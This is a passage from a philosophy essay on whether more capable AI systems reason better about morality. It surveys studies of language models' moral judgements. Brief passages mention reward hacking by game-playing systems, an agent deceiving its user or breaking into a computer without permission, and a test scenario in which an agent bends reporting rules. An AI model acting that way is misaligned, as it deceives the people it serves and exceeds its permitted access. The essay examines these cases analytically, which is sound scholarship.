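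Dung also draws some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game. This supports the idea that skill and goals can vary separately, but mostly in narrow tasks. He leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have.

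Müller and Cannon doubt that it is enough to say that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether that combination is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation could still have other motivations, such as the paperclip machine's very strong motivation to make paperclips.

Acquiring new goals might not improve a machine's behaviour either. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that even a superintelligence with enormous knowledge might be unable to act, because the goals it might adopt could conflict. He calls this a realistic possibility but draws no firm conclusion. A conflict would paralyse a machine only if it had no way to settle how much each goal mattered, and Ross's doctor can still act without a principle for weighing honesty against her patient's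 fear.

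## Evidence from tests of AI systems

Researchers can put moral questions to existing AI systems, though none of these is a superintelligence. Most of these tests use language models, which learn to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. Developers then train the models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. If moral competence comes with skill at prediction and planning, models that are better at other difficult tasks should also do better on moral ones.

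*MoReBench* (2025), a study of moral reasoning in 14 models, mentions that Google's Gemini models had reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming competitions. Stronger models have appeared since. Competitions are an imperfect measure of instrumental rationality, though. A competition problem comes with all the relevant information and a few hours to solve it, whereas an agent pursuing a goal in the world may have to forecast other people's reactions and stick to a plan for months. So comparing moral scores with competition scores gives only indirect evidence about foresight and planning.

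### Comparisons with people

Some early programs copied one person's judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly four duties bore on each possible response and marked the response she thought right. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. Ross thought that no principle fixes how much each duty weighs. MedEthEx supplies such a principle, but the principle only approximates how the trainer weighs the duties, and the program cannot learn from two trainers who disagree.

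Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described in 2021 and again in a 2025 journal article, was trained on many people's judgements about everyday situations. Such a system can predict what people would say about new cases, but it will also copy any mistake that most of those people share.

General-purpose language models can give reasons as well as verdicts, and people often like the reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above ones written by people. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral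 reasoning, study finds*, people found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

These ratings show that people like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is right. A frightened patient might well prefer a doctor who tells her the operation is entirely safe, even if it isn't. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that wording explains GPT-4's high ratings in the earlier study.

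Other researchers have checked how closely models match people's opinions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work by Matthew Grizzard, who compared ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations by GPT-4o, an older model and 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, because the models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. These differences need not be mistakes, since the human average could be wrong.

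### Answers that depend on the wording

Researchers have also tested whether models' answers are consistent. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and more strongly inclined to do nothing when a moral rule conflicted with the best overall outcome.

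Favouring inaction may not be an error, since many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A second study, with 490 people, found a clearer fault in every model except GPT-4o. These models tended to answer "no", so their advice about the same choice depended on the question's wording. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether it would tell the patient the truth, and "no" again when asked whether it would keep the truth from her. People did not show this bias.

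Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Professional philosophers also change their judgements when the order of cases changes, so someone can know a good deal about ethics and still be somewhat inconsistent. But the order of two cases can at least draw attention to a real similarity between them, whereas the label on an option has nothing to do with the case. A model whose verdict depends on the label is probably not relying entirely on moral considerations. Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be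 more consistent.

### Whether other abilities predict moral reasoning

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues designed *MoReBench* to score reasoning instead of verdicts. They recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must act by itself. In one of these, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

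Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, positive for things that good reasoning should include and negative for things it should avoid. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks a text against the criteria one by one. The 14 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. On average, they satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about explaining how different moral considerations fit together.

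The researchers concluded that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predict its moral reasoning. The correlations between moral scores and four other measures ranged from −0.245 to 0.216: users' preferences, a difficult general examination, a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems. If this conclusion is right, it counts against the plan in the essay *Can AI do philosophy?* to trust whichever superintelligence did best on questions with checkable answers.

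The evidence for this conclusion is limited. With only 14 models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show up as 0.2. The main results also come from "thinking traces", the text a model produces before its answer, and for many commercial models the researchers could see only a summary of this text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for fitting considerations together (26.9%), but it came first out of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar scored final answers instead. Its low score may therefore reflect what the summary left out.

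Whether larger models score higher depends on whether the scores are corrected for the length of the models' traces. The largest model did not have the highest raw score in any of the five model families. Smaller models tended to write longer traces, which gave them more chances to satisfy a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model led in four of the five families. But their correction divides the score by the length, so a trace twice as long needs twice the raw score to rank equally. This could favour a large model just for being brief, so neither ranking clearly shows whether larger models reason better about ethics.

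Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* scored the models too low. They argue that 44% of the human-written criteria were too specific, because a response could make the right moral point and still fail if it didn't make it in a particular way. When they rewrote these criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 90.2, GPT-5.4 89.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.9. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0.

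Some models also did the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a dilemma. Lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers included. Lists by four small models covered nearly as much, at 81.2% to 86.2%.

The rewritten test is probably too easy to tell strong models from weak ones. More general criteria are easier to satisfy, and language models did the rewriting, with GPT-5.4 proposing changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing them. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody has given humans the same analysis task, so we do not know what a good human score would be.

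The small models' lists are more informative because they suggest that a model needs no great ability at mathematics or planning to list what matters in a moral dilemma. Models may learn these considerations from human writing, which contains a great deal about honesty, fear and patients. Using the considerations well may be harder. For their open-ended answers, the same small models scored 53.5 to 58.4 under the original criteria, while the three stronger models scored 68.2 to 71.9.

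Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* among the studies suggesting that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford to train them carefully in how to respond to moral questions, so the effects of capability and moral training are hard to separate. A better test would compare models with the same moral training but different levels of foresight.

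None of these scores shows that a model has reached the correct moral conclusion. For 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for each of two opposing conclusions, and the two sets received nearly equal average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. That makes the test fair to people with different views. But if there is a fact about what someone in such a dilemma ought to do, at least one of the two conclusions is wrong.

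Another 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a given moral theory. The models averaged 65.9% for Kant's theory of duty and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. A model could do well on this test without knowing which theory is true, just as a student can write a good utilitarian essay one week and a good Kantian one the next.

### Reproducing, knowing and understanding

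If a model correctly answers that the doctor should not tell her patient the operation is entirely safe, it may only be reproducing what people would say. It may instead know that the lie would be wrong because it learned this from people who know, as Eleanor learned from Mary that eating meat is wrong. Or it may understand why the lie would be wrong.

It is especially hard to test whether a model knows a moral judgement by testimony or only reproduces it, since the answer is the same in both cases. To know by testimony that lying is wrong, a model would need something like a belief that it is wrong, not just a record of people saying so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, which is that a model can produce answers from several incompatible moral standpoints. The model may still have a view of its own, just as a playwright can have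 one and still write a convincing speech for a murderer. But one good answer is not enough to show which view, if any, the model relies on when it makes a decision.

Understanding may be easier to test, at least if it involves the ability to judge new cases, as Hills thinks. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of what matters morally). According to UAB Reporter (2026), they propose testing models on strange, newly invented dilemmas, since models have learned from most of the familiar ones and the commentary on them. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

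Haas and colleagues also propose varying the details of each case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party, but not when told that the lie happened on a Tuesday rather than a Monday.

Someone has to mark the answers to these tests, and a language model that marks them needs the skill being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements instead of comparing them with a human's. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses transitivity. For example, a model that ranks honesty above kindness and kindness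 above loyalty would also have to rank honesty above loyalty.

Failing such tests is more informative than passing them, as it is with people. But a system that fails the ranking test might not have made a mistake, if Ross was right that a duty's weight depends on the case.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most test questions also make the task easier by pointing out the morally important facts and leaving out the trivial ones. They want to test whether a model can pick out the relevant features itself, say what reasons they provide, weigh them, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise when it needs to know more. For the frightened patient, a tester could mention her estranged son in the middle of a long description of the ward, or leave him out and see whether the model asks why she wants to know about the danger. This would test the skill of noticing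 what matters morally, which Aristotle and Murdoch thought important and most of the other tests leave out.

An accurate predictor of human judgements could still pass all of these tests, since people also take account of surprise parties and ignore the day of the week. Prediction would be a less plausible explanation if the model identified a moral mistake that nearly all its sources shared. For example, a model could be trained only on texts from before 1700, when support for slavery was almost universal. If it concluded from what those texts contained about pain and fairness that slavery was wrong, and maintained this under questioning, it would have done more than repeat the prevailing opinion. It might still have taken the idea from a few dissenters, but it would have had to favour their view over the majority's.

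Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A realist who rejects internalism need not require all of these for moral knowledge.

### What misconduct shows

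When an AI agent deceives its user or breaks into a computer it has no permission to use, this does not show that it didn't know the act was wrong. Like Railton's Knave, the agent might readily agree that the break-in was wrong and explain why.

Even if the agent knew the rule against breaking into computers, it might have failed to notice during the task that the rule applied. Asking an agent whether it may break into a computer draws its attention to the moral issue, but in the middle of a long technical job it has to notice the issue itself. Testers could look for this failure by giving the agent similar jobs and checking whether it ever identifies the problem before it acts. If it does and goes ahead anyway, the failure is one of motivation.

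Good conduct is just as hard to interpret. Myers and Everett point out that training on human ratings makes a system behave as people prefer, but does not necessarily make it care about their welfare.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Myers and Everett tested whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine studies, whose plans they registered in advance, with 3,895 participants in total. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They also read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as either extremely high or very low. People expected the highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was human or artificial. In another study, participants read that a breakthrough had suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. This raised their estimates of OmegaAI's morality more than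 Tom's.

The participants may have taken "intelligence" to mean something like wisdom. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told people that it meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also separated moral competence (knowing people's moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair).

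In a study of 362 people, a sudden increase in intelligence raised ratings of both Tom's and OmegaAI's moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose less, but the rise was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56). People also trusted OmegaAI more after the change, but their trust in Tom did not increase.

In the last study, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected the agent to become more competent, better motivated, more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a larger improvement in motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger.

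The inference about competence is reasonable, because an agent that is better at reaching its goals will often be better at learning what people approve of and at foreseeing harm. But answering the questions mostly required knowing human norms, not judging whether those norms are right.

The inference about motivation is much more doubtful. The only change described was in the agent's ability to reach its goals, which is no reason to think that its goals had improved. Myers and Everett accept that people's expectations may be roughly correct about current systems, since developers train capable models to behave well. But people who attribute the good behaviour to intelligence could badly misjudge a capable model that has not had this training.
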